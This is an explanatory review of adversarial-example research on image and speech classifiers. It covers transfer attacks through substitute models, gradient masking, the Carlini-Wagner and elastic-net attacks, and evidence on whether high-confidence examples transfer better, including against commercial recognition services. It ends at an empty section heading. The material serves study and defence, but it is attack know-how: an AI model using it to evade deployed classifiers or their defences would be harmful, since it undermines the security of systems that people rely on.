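# High-confidence adversarial examples: transfer between classifiers and attacks on gradient-masking defences

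## What are adversarial examples, transfer and gradient masking?

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed a set of pictures so little that a person could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Many adversarial examples also fool classifiers that the attacker never had access to. Researchers call this transfer, and it matters for security because owners of commercial classifiers rarely publish how their systems work.

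Since about 2017, many researchers have held that an adversarial example transfers to a second classifier more often if the first mislabels it with greater confidence. They have also held that these high-confidence examples get past defences that work by hiding gradients.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as input, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people treat as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability.

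Suppose a classifier with three classes, "3", "8" and "5", gives a picture of a 3 the logits 4, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. An attacker who wants the label "8" might find an altered picture with logits 3, 3.5 and 1, or another with logits 1, 9 and 0. The classifier labels both "8", but the first only narrowly. The margin, which is the logit of the wrong class minus the highest logit among the other classes, is 0.5 for the first picture and 8 for the second. Confidence here means this margin, unless a study measures it another way. Probability is a less useful scale because it already exceeds 0.999 at a margin of 8 and can barely increase further.

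### Following the gradient

Training a network means adjusting its internal parameters to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The input gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter, so the attacker can use it to decide whether to brighten or darken that pixel. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for all the pixels in one pass.

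The simplest way to use it comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the parameters and J the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the method's success with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If the picture has n pixels and the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε · m · n. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the score moves by 19.6, although each pixel contributes only a small part of that. Neural networks are linear enough for the same method to work on them. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (a type of neural network then in wide use)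 mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable, yet about half still got the right label. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the network they were made for to zero.

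FGSM takes one step. Iterative attacks such as I-FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller ones, compute the gradient afresh each time, and pull the picture back whenever it strays too far from the original. "Too far" requires a measure of distance, and four are in common use:

- L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ.
- L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels.
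- L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes.
- L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance by which the attacker may change an input. A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, so it tends to stop just past the decision boundary, the border in the space of possible inputs where the label changes. A maximum-confidence attack searches for the most confident misclassification within a fixed budget.

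An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs one particular wrong label, called the target class. "Target model" is a separate term for the classifier that the attacker wants to fool.

Attackers differ in what they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, they have the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, they have neither, though some can still send the model inputs and see the scores or labels it returns. In the strictest black-box setting, the attacker can't query the model before submitting the finished example, and so relies entirely on transfer.

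### A transfer attack from start to finish

In a transfer attack, the attacker obtains a source model, computes adversarial examples on it with full white-box access, and submits them to the target model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this against a neural network run by MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for customers but gave them access only over the internet. The researchers could submit an image and see the label it received, but they knew nothing about the network's layers or parameters.

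Papernot and colleagues first built a source model, which they called a substitute. The aim is for its decision boundaries to resemble the target's, which matters more than its accuracy. The attacker starts with a very small set of pictures (ten of each digit would be enough for a digit classifier), has the target model label them, and trains any type of network suited to images on those labels. The attacker then computes how the substitute's output changes with each pixel and makes new pictures by shifting each pixel a small step in the direction given by the sign of that change. This produces pictures where the substitute's output varies. The target model labels these too, and the attacker trains the substitute again on the enlarged set. When Papernot and colleagues chose new queries using random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn from them.

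The attacker knows all the substitute's parameters, so crafting adversarial examples by following its gradients is straightforward. MetaMind's network mislabelled 84.24% of the examples made this way. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of examples made on simpler substitutes that used logistic regression, a linear method. These transfer rates are percentages of all the examples crafted on the substitute.

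An attacker who expects the target to be an ordinary image classifier can skip the first stage and download a trained network, which is now the usual set-up in research. Transfer rates vary widely, and success on the source model is a poor guide to success on other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made untargeted examples on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Examples made with ten steps of I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, but they fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, only 36.5% of the time and ViT, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. Examples made with one-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time but did better on the other two, at 54.6% on VGG-16 and 11.9% on ViT. These rates count every example, including those that failed on ResNet-50.

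### The first reports of transfer

The first work on adversarial examples in deep networks also reported transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training pictures into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks on each, so that the source and target models shared no training pictures. They made minimum-distance examples that fooled the source model every time. A target with the same architecture, trained on the other half, mislabelled 5.9% of them. Random noise of about the same size caused an error rate of 2.4%, so the transfer effect was real but small.

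They then stretched the same changes, keeping the direction and raising the standard deviation from about 0.06 to 0.1. The transfer rate rose from 5.9% to 43%, while random noise of the new size still caused only 2.7% errors. The experiment varied the size of the change, and the published results give no confidence figures. Stretching a change that has just crossed the boundary would normally carry the picture deeper into the wrong class, so the result is at most indirect evidence for the claim about confidence.

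The idea of attacking through a source model appeared in the same year. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tried to get malicious PDF files past a detector that counted keywords in a file's structure. Removing keywords can break a PDF but adding them is easy, so the attack only added keywords, and its limit was an L1 distance, the total number added. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear detector that the attacker knew completely. The attack worked almost as well when it used a source model, which they called a surrogate, trained on just 100 files labelled by the target.

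The same paper contains an early argument for high-confidence attacks. Biggio and colleagues reasoned that a sample that barely crosses the boundary is easy to stop, because the defender need only shift the decision threshold a little. A better strategy is to use a sample that the classifier gets wrong "with high confidence". They argued this from the geometry of the problem and did not compare more and less confident samples. They also cautioned that the source model's scores are unreliable far from any training data, so a strongly negative score there (negative meaning "harmless") need not carry over to the target. To address this, they added a term to the attack that drew samples towards regions full of legitimate files.

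*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) later extended the substitute method from neural networks to any kind of machine-learning classifier.

### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when they do not help an attacker find adversarial examples, even though such examples still exist. Masking leaves the decision boundary where it was but makes the loss flat or jagged around the original image. An attacker who follows the gradient to increase the loss therefore makes no progress or moves erratically.

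Gradient masking can happen unintentionally. In the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues, the neural networks looked much harder to evade than the other detectors because their scores were almost flat away from the boundary, so for many files the attack could not start. Adding the term that pulled samples towards legitimate files gave the attack a direction to follow, and it could then evade the networks.

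A defence that masks gradients can therefore score well in a white-box test yet protect very little. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes the typical symptom, which is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail. This should not happen with a sound defence, because a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more. Transfer is one possible cause, since an attacker who computes the example on an undefended source model doesn't need the target's gradients.

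### The claim as it stood in 2019

Demontis, Melis and colleagues make both claims in one sentence of *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018, presented at USENIX Security in 2019). They write that it is "now widely acknowledged" that higher-confidence attacks have a better chance of transferring to the target classifier, "and even of bypassing countermeasures based on gradient masking", and they cite three earlier works as evidence. They were studying which properties of the source and target models favour transfer, and they used maximum-confidence attacks because they took the benefit of confidence as settled. The accompanying drawing shows a minimum-distance example just over the boundary and a maximum-confidence one further in, but it is an illustration and plots no data.

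*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016; published 2017) describes an attack with a setting, κ, for the margin that the example must reach on the source model. Carlini and Wagner raised κ step by step on MNIST and recorded how often the examples transferred, first to an ordinary network and then to one protected by defensive distillation, a defence that leaves gradients close to zero. The experiment bears directly on both claims, but it covers only one dataset and one defence. A 2019 survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, repeats the finding that raising κ raises transferability.

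The citation for gradient masking is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. Most of their attacks were white-box and repaired or replaced the missing gradient. They used high-confidence examples made on an undefended classifier only once, against a method for detecting adversarial examples.

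The third work, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), improves transfer with a different method, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. The attack can also use several source models at once by combining their logits. Dong, Liao and colleagues compare computing an adversarial example to training a network, and argue that using more models or a steadier optimiser makes the example generalise better. In the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, adding momentum to I-FGSM raised the transfer rate from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9% on the same budget, with almost no change in success on ResNet-50 itself. This supports the gain from momentum, but it doesn't show that higher confidence improves transfer. The three cited works rest on different experiments, so each needs checking separately against the claim it is cited for.

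## How does an attacker make a misclassification more confident?

To get a large margin, an attacker can fix the margin in advance and search for the smallest change to the image that reaches it, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does. Alternatively, the attacker can fix the size of the change and make the margin as large as possible, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2013 and Demontis and colleagues did later. The choice affects how to interpret an experiment, because with the first method more confident examples are usually also more heavily altered.

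### Fixing the margin: the Carlini-Wagner attack

The attack starts from the minimum-distance problem. Given an image x and a target class t, find the closest valid image x′ that the classifier labels t. Optimisers that follow gradients can't use the condition on the label directly, because a label jumps from one class to another with no slope in between. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a function f that falls to zero when the attack succeeds, and added it to the distance:

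minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max( max over i≠t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Zᵢ(x′) is the logit of class i, so the inner expression is the margin with its sign reversed. The outer maximum keeps f from falling below −κ. Once the margin reaches κ, raising it further does not lower f, so the attack can lower its objective only by reducing the distance.

The earlier picture of a 3 has logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "3", "8" and "5", so f is 2 when the target class is "8". Two altered versions of it had margins of 0.5 and 8. With κ = 0, f is 0 for both, so the better solution is whichever is closer to the original. With κ = 5, f is −0.5 for the first and −5 for the second, so the second is better as long as its squared distance from the original exceeds the first's by less than 4.5c.

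The constant c therefore sets how much weight the attack gives to margin relative to distance. If c is too small, leaving the picture almost unchanged minimises the objective, and the attack fails. If c is too large, the first steps follow the direction that lowers f fastest, and the result is further from the original than necessary. On MNIST with κ = 0, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though with larger changes. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. When they compared objectives, they used 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of gradient descent. With κ above 0, a round counts as a success only if the margin reaches κ.

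Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step disrupts optimisers that use momentum, because the next step starts from a different point than the one the optimiser computed. If the clipping is inside the objective, a pixel can get stuck beyond the limit, where its gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a valid pixel, so a standard optimiser can run without constraints.

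Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 for their main attacks and described control over confidence as a side benefit. For their transfer experiments, they raised κ from 0 to 40. A higher κ requires larger changes to the image. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) reports results for the same attack on MNIST with a randomly chosen target class. The average L2 distance was 1.97 at κ = 0, 3.32 at κ = 20 and 4.98 at κ = 40. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, the change rises from 0.07 to 0.18 per pixel between κ = 0 and κ = 40. The largest change to any single pixel averaged 0.51 at κ = 0 and 0.92 at κ = 40, which is most of the way from black to white.

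The figures for κ = 20 and κ = 40 cover only the examples that also fooled a second network, so the three averages are over different sets of images. The trend also holds when each image is paired with its easiest target class. Practically every image is then included in the average from κ = 30 upwards, and the average distance grows from 2.83 at κ = 30 to 4.70 at κ = 60. An experiment that raises κ and finds more transfer has therefore changed both the confidence and the size of the alteration.

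### Fixing the change: the maximum-confidence attack

Biggio and colleagues worked with two classes and a single score g, positive for malicious inputs and negative for harmless ones. Their attacker minimises g(x) while keeping x within a distance d_max of the original sample. Demontis and colleagues write the same idea as

maximise ℓ(y, x′, w) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

with lower and upper bounds on each feature. Here y is the true label, +1 or −1, w stands for the classifier's parameters, and the loss ℓ is −y times the classifier's score. With two classes, this loss is the margin by which the classifier is wrong, so maximising the loss maximises confidence directly. *Wild Patterns* (2017) extends the attack to many classes, with an error-generic version that accepts any wrong class and an error-specific version that aims for a chosen one.

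Both papers solve this with projected gradient steps, as in PGD, and stop once the objective barely changes. Demontis and colleagues choose the length of each step with a line search, and their attack usually converges after about a hundred steps. For non-linear classifiers, they run it twice, once from the original input and once from a random example of the opposite class moved into the permitted region, because a single run can get stuck in a poor local optimum. The procedure never checks whether the label has changed, so it continues past the decision boundary.

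Biggio and colleagues illustrated this with a handwritten 3 that they wanted a linear classifier to accept as a 7. Each step added 10 grey levels to the total change, up to a limit of 5,000, where the full range of one pixel is 255. They show the first image that the classifier got wrong and the image after 500 steps, when the change had reached the limit. Even the later image looks only faintly like a 7, but the classifier reliably mislabels it.

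For a linear classifier, the two formulations produce the same examples. If the score is g(x) = w·x + b, the shortest path to the boundary runs along w and has length |g(x)|/‖w‖. Suppose g(x) = 2 and ‖w‖ = 4. A minimum-distance attack under L2 moves the input by 0.5. An attack that must reach a margin of 10 on the wrong side moves it by (2 + 10)/4 = 3, and an attack with a budget of 3 reaches a margin of exactly 10. Each κ therefore corresponds to a budget that depends on the input's initial distance from the boundary. In a neural network, the gradient's direction changes as the image changes, so the correspondence is only approximate.

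### Adding an L1 penalty: the elastic-net attack

Chen and colleagues kept Carlini and Wagner's f, including κ, and changed the measure of distance:

minimise c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

Setting β = 0 gives the Carlini-Wagner attack. The added L1 term makes the attack alter fewer pixels by larger amounts. A squared distance barely penalises very small changes, so the Carlini-Wagner attack spreads them over many pixels. An L1 distance penalises every unit of change equally, including the first, so an attack that includes it leaves pixels with little influence on f unchanged.

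The tanh substitution does not work well here. When Chen and colleagues tried it on MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average L1 distance only from 22.5 to 22.3. They switched to an iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which adds a correction after each gradient step. If a pixel differs from its original value by β or less, ISTA resets it to that value. Otherwise, ISTA moves the pixel β closer to its original value and clips it to the valid range. With β = 0.001, a pixel that has moved from 0.300 to 0.3004 returns to 0.300, and one that has moved to 0.350 goes to 0.349. With ISTA, the same increase in β cut the average L1 distance from 22.6 to 13.6.

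Most of the experiments used β = 0.001. At κ = 0 this gave an average L1 distance of 17.4, against 22.5 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, with almost the same L2 distance (2.00 against 1.97) and a somewhat larger maximum change per pixel. Higher confidence required a larger distance here too, and at κ = 40 the average L1 distance was 52.3, again counting only examples that transferred.

### Why measure confidence in logits?

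With two classes, softmax gives the winning class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, and the losing class the rest.

| Margin | Probability of the winning class | Probability of the losing class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

At a margin of 20, the winning probability is about 2 billionths below 1. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, whose spacing just below 1 is about 6 in 100 million, so the computer stores the probability as exactly 1 once the margin reaches about 17. Margins of 20 and 40 therefore give the same stored probability, although they are the middle and end of the range Carlini and Wagner explored.

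Adversarial examples that all count as high-confidence by their softmax output can have very different logits. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) altered a photograph of an arctic fox until ResNet-50 labelled it "radio" with a probability of 1, and then continued altering it. They show three versions, all with a probability of 1, whose top logits are roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, a fortyfold range. The highest logit that network produced for any unaltered picture in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23.

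In their second construction, Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two wrong classes together, so that both grew far beyond the rest while staying close to each other. The winning probability stayed near 0.6, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.4 between the two logits. Yet the longer they optimised these examples on one network, the more often the examples fooled another, so the margin did not predict transfer either. They put no limit on the size of the change, so larger changes could explain the increase. But the margin measures only the lead over the runner-up, and an example can be far from its correct class even when that lead is small.

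The choice between logits and probabilities also affects whether an attack works. Carlini and Wagner tested the same objective in both forms, using random target classes on MNIST. The attack always succeeded with the difference between logits, but only 44% of the time with the difference between softmax probabilities. The probability form does worse because the target's logit rises almost linearly along a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, so its probability is flat at first and then climbs steeply. A constant c large enough to move the image off the flat part is far too large once the climb begins. One of the probability-based objectives required an average c of a million.

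### Why cross-entropy stalls

An attacker can minimise cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which in a targeted attack is −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability of the target class. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, this succeeded every time, but the average L2 distance for random targets was 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit difference. The gradient of cross-entropy shows a more basic problem with using it to increase confidence.

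A network's last layer computes each logit as zᵢ = Wᵢ·φ + bᵢ, where φ is the list of features that the earlier layers have extracted from the image and Wᵢ is the list of weights for class i. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, work out the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to those features:

∂L/∂φ = −Σᵢ pᵢ (Wₜ − Wᵢ)

Each term in the sum moves the features towards the target class and away from class i, weighted by the probability of class i. With two classes, the gradient is the direction that widens the margin fastest, multiplied by the losing class's probability in the table. That factor is 0.00005 at a margin of 10 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a margin of 20, so the gradient almost vanishes soon after the attack succeeds.

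Rounding can shrink the gradient further. *S⁴ST* (2024) writes the part of the gradient that raises the target's logit as (pₜ − 1)Wₜ. Once the computer rounds pₜ to 1, this part is exactly zero, leaving only a tiny part that lowers the other classes' logits.

Weng and colleagues tracked 50 targeted examples on ResNet-50 as the attack ran. Under cross-entropy, the target's logit and its margin rose sharply in the first few steps. The margin then levelled off at around 10, and the leading logits drifted down together. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the vanishing gradient. That explanation doesn't apply straightforwardly to attacks such as I-FGSM, which keep only the sign of each pixel's gradient and so take a full-sized step however small the gradient is. The gradient's size does matter if the attack adds up gradients from successive steps without rescaling them, because the large early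 gradients outweigh the later ones.

The simplest remedy is to drop the softmax and maximise the target's logit, using the loss −zₜ. Its gradient with respect to the features is −Wₜ whatever the probabilities are, so it does not saturate. In the same experiment, the logit and the margin kept rising for as long as the attack ran. However, the logit loss does not penalise the other classes' logits, which had also risen considerably after many steps.

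Weng and colleagues' remedy keeps cross-entropy but divides all the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. If the attack normally stalls at a margin of 10, it stalls at 50 with T = 5. At T = 20, the curves looked much like those of the logit loss. Weng and colleagues also tried dividing by the current gap between the two highest logits, which needs no tuning. The rescaled gap is always 1, so the target's probability never exceeds 0.73 and the gradient never vanishes.

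Untargeted attacks, which raise the cross-entropy loss −log p for the correct class, have the opposite problem. The gradient is small while the classifier is confidently right and grows as the attack succeeds. Cross-entropy therefore works well once the attack is under way, but the initial gradient may be too small to start it. *S⁴ST* likewise describes cross-entropy as effective for untargeted attacks and troublesome for targeted ones.

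### Comparing confidence between models

The size of a margin depends on the scale of the logits, which is arbitrary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number leaves its decisions and its adversarial examples unchanged. The margins, however, are multiplied by that number. If a network's logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 40, 20 and 10 in a scaled copy, the copy classifies every input as the original does, but κ = 20 on the copy is the same requirement as κ = 2 on the original.

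Real networks differ in logit scale even without deliberate rescaling. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, plotted the top logits of correctly classified images and found very different distributions for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, although both networks classify the same ImageNet pictures. The distributions also varied between classes within one network. Some training methods, such as defensive distillation, shift the scale much further. A setting of κ = 20 is therefore a different requirement on different source models, and a study that compares source models at equal κ may partly be comparing their logit scales. Raising κ does have a consistent meaning within a single source model.

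A defender can use the same distributions to easily detect an adversarial example if the attacker has pushed its logits far enough beyond the normal range. Ozbulak and colleagues set a threshold for each class at the third quartile of its usual top logits plus a multiple of the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half). With a multiple of five, the test flagged no genuine image on any of the five networks they tried.

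Some attacks use a ratio of logit differences, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduces a difference-of-logits ratio, which divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten, or adding ten to each, does not change the ratio. Its purpose was to keep white-box attacks from failing on classifiers with very large logits, where rounding turns the cross-entropy gradient into zero. Transfer studies that vary κ generally report the raw margin.

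Converting margins to probabilities would not give a common scale either. A classifier is calibrated if about 90% of the inputs to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 belong to the class it names. A network that is calibrated on ordinary photographs need not be calibrated on inputs that an attacker has selected for being wrong. ResNet-50 gave "radio" a probability of 1 for all three versions of the arctic fox.

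## Do more confident adversarial examples transfer more often?

More confident adversarial examples transfer more often between small digit classifiers, where the transfer rate rises from about 1% to nearly 100% as κ increases. The gain is smaller between large classifiers of photographs, and against commercial services raising κ sometimes doesn't increase transfer at all. In most of these experiments, the more confident examples were also altered more, which could account for some of the gain.

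### Digit classifiers

Carlini and Wagner trained two networks with the same architecture on MNIST, giving each network half of the training data. They attacked one network with κ set to values from 0 to 40 and tested the adversarial examples on the other, measuring both targeted and untargeted transfer. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly from κ = 0 to κ = 20, then stayed close to 100%.

This is the most direct support for the claim about confidence, but the conditions made transfer more likely. The two networks had the same architecture and the same kind of training data, and the task was easy enough that such networks classify about 99.5% of digits correctly. The attack could also change a digit as much as needed to reach κ, and Carlini and Wagner did not report how large the changes were in this experiment.

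Chen and colleagues did report distances. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack and their own elastic-net attack on an ordinary MNIST network, at 13 values of κ from 0 to 60. Their target model was a defensively distilled network, which is harder to fool than an ordinary one, so their transfer rates are not directly comparable with the baseline. They attacked 1,000 digits, each with a random target class, and counted a transfer only if the distilled network output that class. An attack that failed on the source model also counted as a failure to transfer. The distances in the table are averages over the examples that transferred.

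| κ | Carlini-Wagner: transfer rate | Carlini-Wagner: L2 distance | Elastic-net: transfer rate | Elastic-net: L2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.03 | 0.6% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 2.00 | 8.4% | 1.99 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 3.32 | 37.0% | 2.99 |
| 25 | 62.9% | 3.84 | 58.0% | 3.45 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 4.15 | 76.3% | 3.91 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 4.98 | 95.2% | 4.81 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 5.64 | 98.6% | 5.76 |
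| 60 | 67.9% | 6.40 | 90.0% | 6.42 |

With both attacks, most of the gain in transfer comes between κ = 10 and κ = 30. Chen and colleagues present the elastic-net attack as more transferable than the Carlini-Wagner attack, and its peak transfer rate was higher, at 98.6% against 87.4%. At equal κ, however, the Carlini-Wagner attack was ahead by two to seven percentage points from κ = 15 to κ = 30, and the elastic-net attack was ahead from κ = 35 upwards. With 1,000 digits, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance, but a seven-point gap is unlikely to be.

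Both attacks transfer less often at the highest settings. Chen and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may fail to find any image with such a large margin, in which case the attack has failed on the source model. This explanation fits the distances measured at κ = 60, where the most heavily altered pixel in a transferred Carlini-Wagner example had changed by 0.98 on average, out of a possible 1, so the attack had little room to make larger changes. The decline is therefore not evidence that an example becomes less transferable once its confidence is too high.

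Even on MNIST, results vary between studies. At κ = 40, Carlini and Wagner reported 100% transfer to a distilled network, while Chen and colleagues got 87.4% with the same attack.

### Near and distant target labels

How much κ helps depends heavily on the target label. Chen and colleagues also attacked each digit towards all nine wrong classes and reported the easiest and hardest cases separately. In the easiest case, the Carlini-Wagner attack transferred 42.2% of the time at κ = 10 and 92.9% at κ = 20. In the hardest case, it transferred 2.4% of the time at κ = 20, peaked at 30.5% at κ = 35 and never succeeded at κ = 55 or above. The elastic-net attack reached 87.0% in the hardest case, at κ = 50. Most of its overall advantage comes from such difficult targets.

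Speech recognition shows a more extreme version of the same pattern. A speech recogniser outputs a whole sentence, so an attacker can choose from a vast number of targets, most of them nothing like what the speaker said. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source neural speech recogniser, changing only the random seed that sets the network's starting parameters. They then picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and altered them so that one copy would transcribe each as a command such as "open the door".

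Abdullah and colleagues made both low-confidence examples with little audible distortion and high-confidence examples with a lot of it. Confidence is the probability that the source model gives to the transcription, and "high" means above 0.9. None of the 17,243 examples transferred, and the command did not appear even among the ten most likely transcriptions on any other copy. Training more networks with identical seeds made no difference, which they attribute to small random variations in how graphics processors carry out the training.

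They suspected that the attack was the cause, since it tends to stop near the decision boundary. So they switched to PGD, limited the change to 5% under L∞ distance, and kept only examples with confidence above 0.9. This gave 239,968 more examples, and again none transferred.

Abdullah and colleagues then made the task as easy as they could by replacing the target command with the source model's own second choice of transcription, which usually differs from the correct sentence by a few similar-sounding words. With this target, 6.5% of low-confidence examples and 40% of high-confidence ones transferred. With the third most likely transcription, the figures were 3.0% and 31%. High-confidence examples thus transferred six and ten times as often when the target was close to the correct sentence, but higher confidence did not help when the target was an unrelated command. The high-confidence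 recordings were also more distorted, so this experiment does not separate the effect of confidence from that of distortion.

### Photograph classifiers

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven architecture families. They drew 1,000 photographs from the validation set, left out those that the source model misclassified, and tested transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of models. Raising κ improved the untargeted transfer of elastic-net examples, but improved that of Carlini-Wagner examples only slightly. Even with a large κ, examples from both attacks transferred far less often than those from I-FGSM, which has no κ setting.

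The way Su and colleagues counted transfers may understate how useful κ is. They divided successful transfers by all examples, including those that had failed on the source model, and such failures became more common as κ rose. On MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network designed for phones, almost no attack reached κ = 40, even though this network was one of the easiest of the 18 to fool. Su and colleagues attribute this to differences in logit scale between the networks.

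Suppose an attack with κ = 0 always succeeds on the source model and 20% of its examples transfer. With κ = 40, half of the attempts reach the required margin and 40% of those transfer. If none of the failed attempts fool the target model, the transfer rate over all attempts is 20% in both cases, although the confident examples transferred twice as often. An attacker can discard failed attempts before submitting anything, so the rate among successful examples is often more relevant.

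The comparison with I-FGSM is also weak evidence about confidence, because the attacks changed the images by very different amounts. The Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks minimise the change, whereas Su and colleagues gave I-FGSM a fixed budget, ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 in their main comparison. I-FGSM needed an average change of only 0.03 to 0.04 to force a random target class on AlexNet, the most robust of the 18 networks, so the budget was roughly eight times what the attack needed. I-FGSM may well have reached large margins with this budget, but Su and colleagues did not report them.

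Chen and colleagues instead ran I-FGSM by searching for the smallest ε that worked on each image. It had the lowest transfer rate of the attacks they compared, below 2% for random target classes. The datasets and target models differ, but the results most likely contrast because a large budget moves the image far past the decision boundary, while the smallest successful one leaves it just across.

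Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested the claim on image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They trained source models on ten ImageNet classes with about 500 pictures each. They combined different source models with nine attacks to get 180 settings, and used 200 photographs per setting to make 36,000 adversarial examples. The services return several labels with a score for each, so Mao and colleagues counted an example as misclassified if no acceptable name for the true class scored above a threshold of 50% for Google and Amazon, or 10% for Alibaba and Baidu.

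Mao and colleagues computed the gap between the two highest logits on the source model for every example, and the same gap after softmax. They sorted the examples into five bands by gap size and checked whether higher bands succeeded more often. Success rose almost linearly across the softmax bands, but across the logit bands it rose clearly only for Baidu. They concluded that the softmax gap is what matters for transfer, and that κ is neither a good measure of transferability nor a good way to increase it.

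The statistics support this conclusion only weakly. In the regression, the success measure rose by 0.010 per band for the softmax gap (p = 0.002, confidence interval 0.004 to 0.014) and by 0.005 per band for the logit gap (p = 0.303, confidence interval −0.005 to 0.015). The logit interval contains the whole softmax interval. Only the softmax slope is statistically significant, but that gives little reason to believe that the two slopes differ.

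Logit gaps would do worse in this analysis partly because Mao and colleagues pooled examples from source models whose logits may be on different scales. Softmax removes part of this difference by compressing all large gaps towards 1. With two classes, a margin of 2.2 already gives a softmax gap of 0.8. The softmax measure therefore mainly separates examples that barely cross the boundary from the rest. If transfer improves quickly at small margins and then levels off, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's baseline, a softmax gap would predict it well even though the margin is the underlying cause.

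Mao and colleagues also varied κ directly, which avoids mixing different attacks. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on four source models and submitted the results to Amazon and Baidu. A larger κ did not always help. With one source model, raising κ from 60 to 200 reduced the number of examples that succeeded on the source and did not improve transfer to Amazon. Transfer may already have levelled off by κ = 60, which is three times the value at which the MNIST curve levelled off, though differences in logit scale make the two values only roughly comparable. Transfer on MNIST levelled off close to 100%, but against a commercial service it can level off much lower, and raising κ past that point does not help the attacker.

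### Does the size of the change explain the gain?

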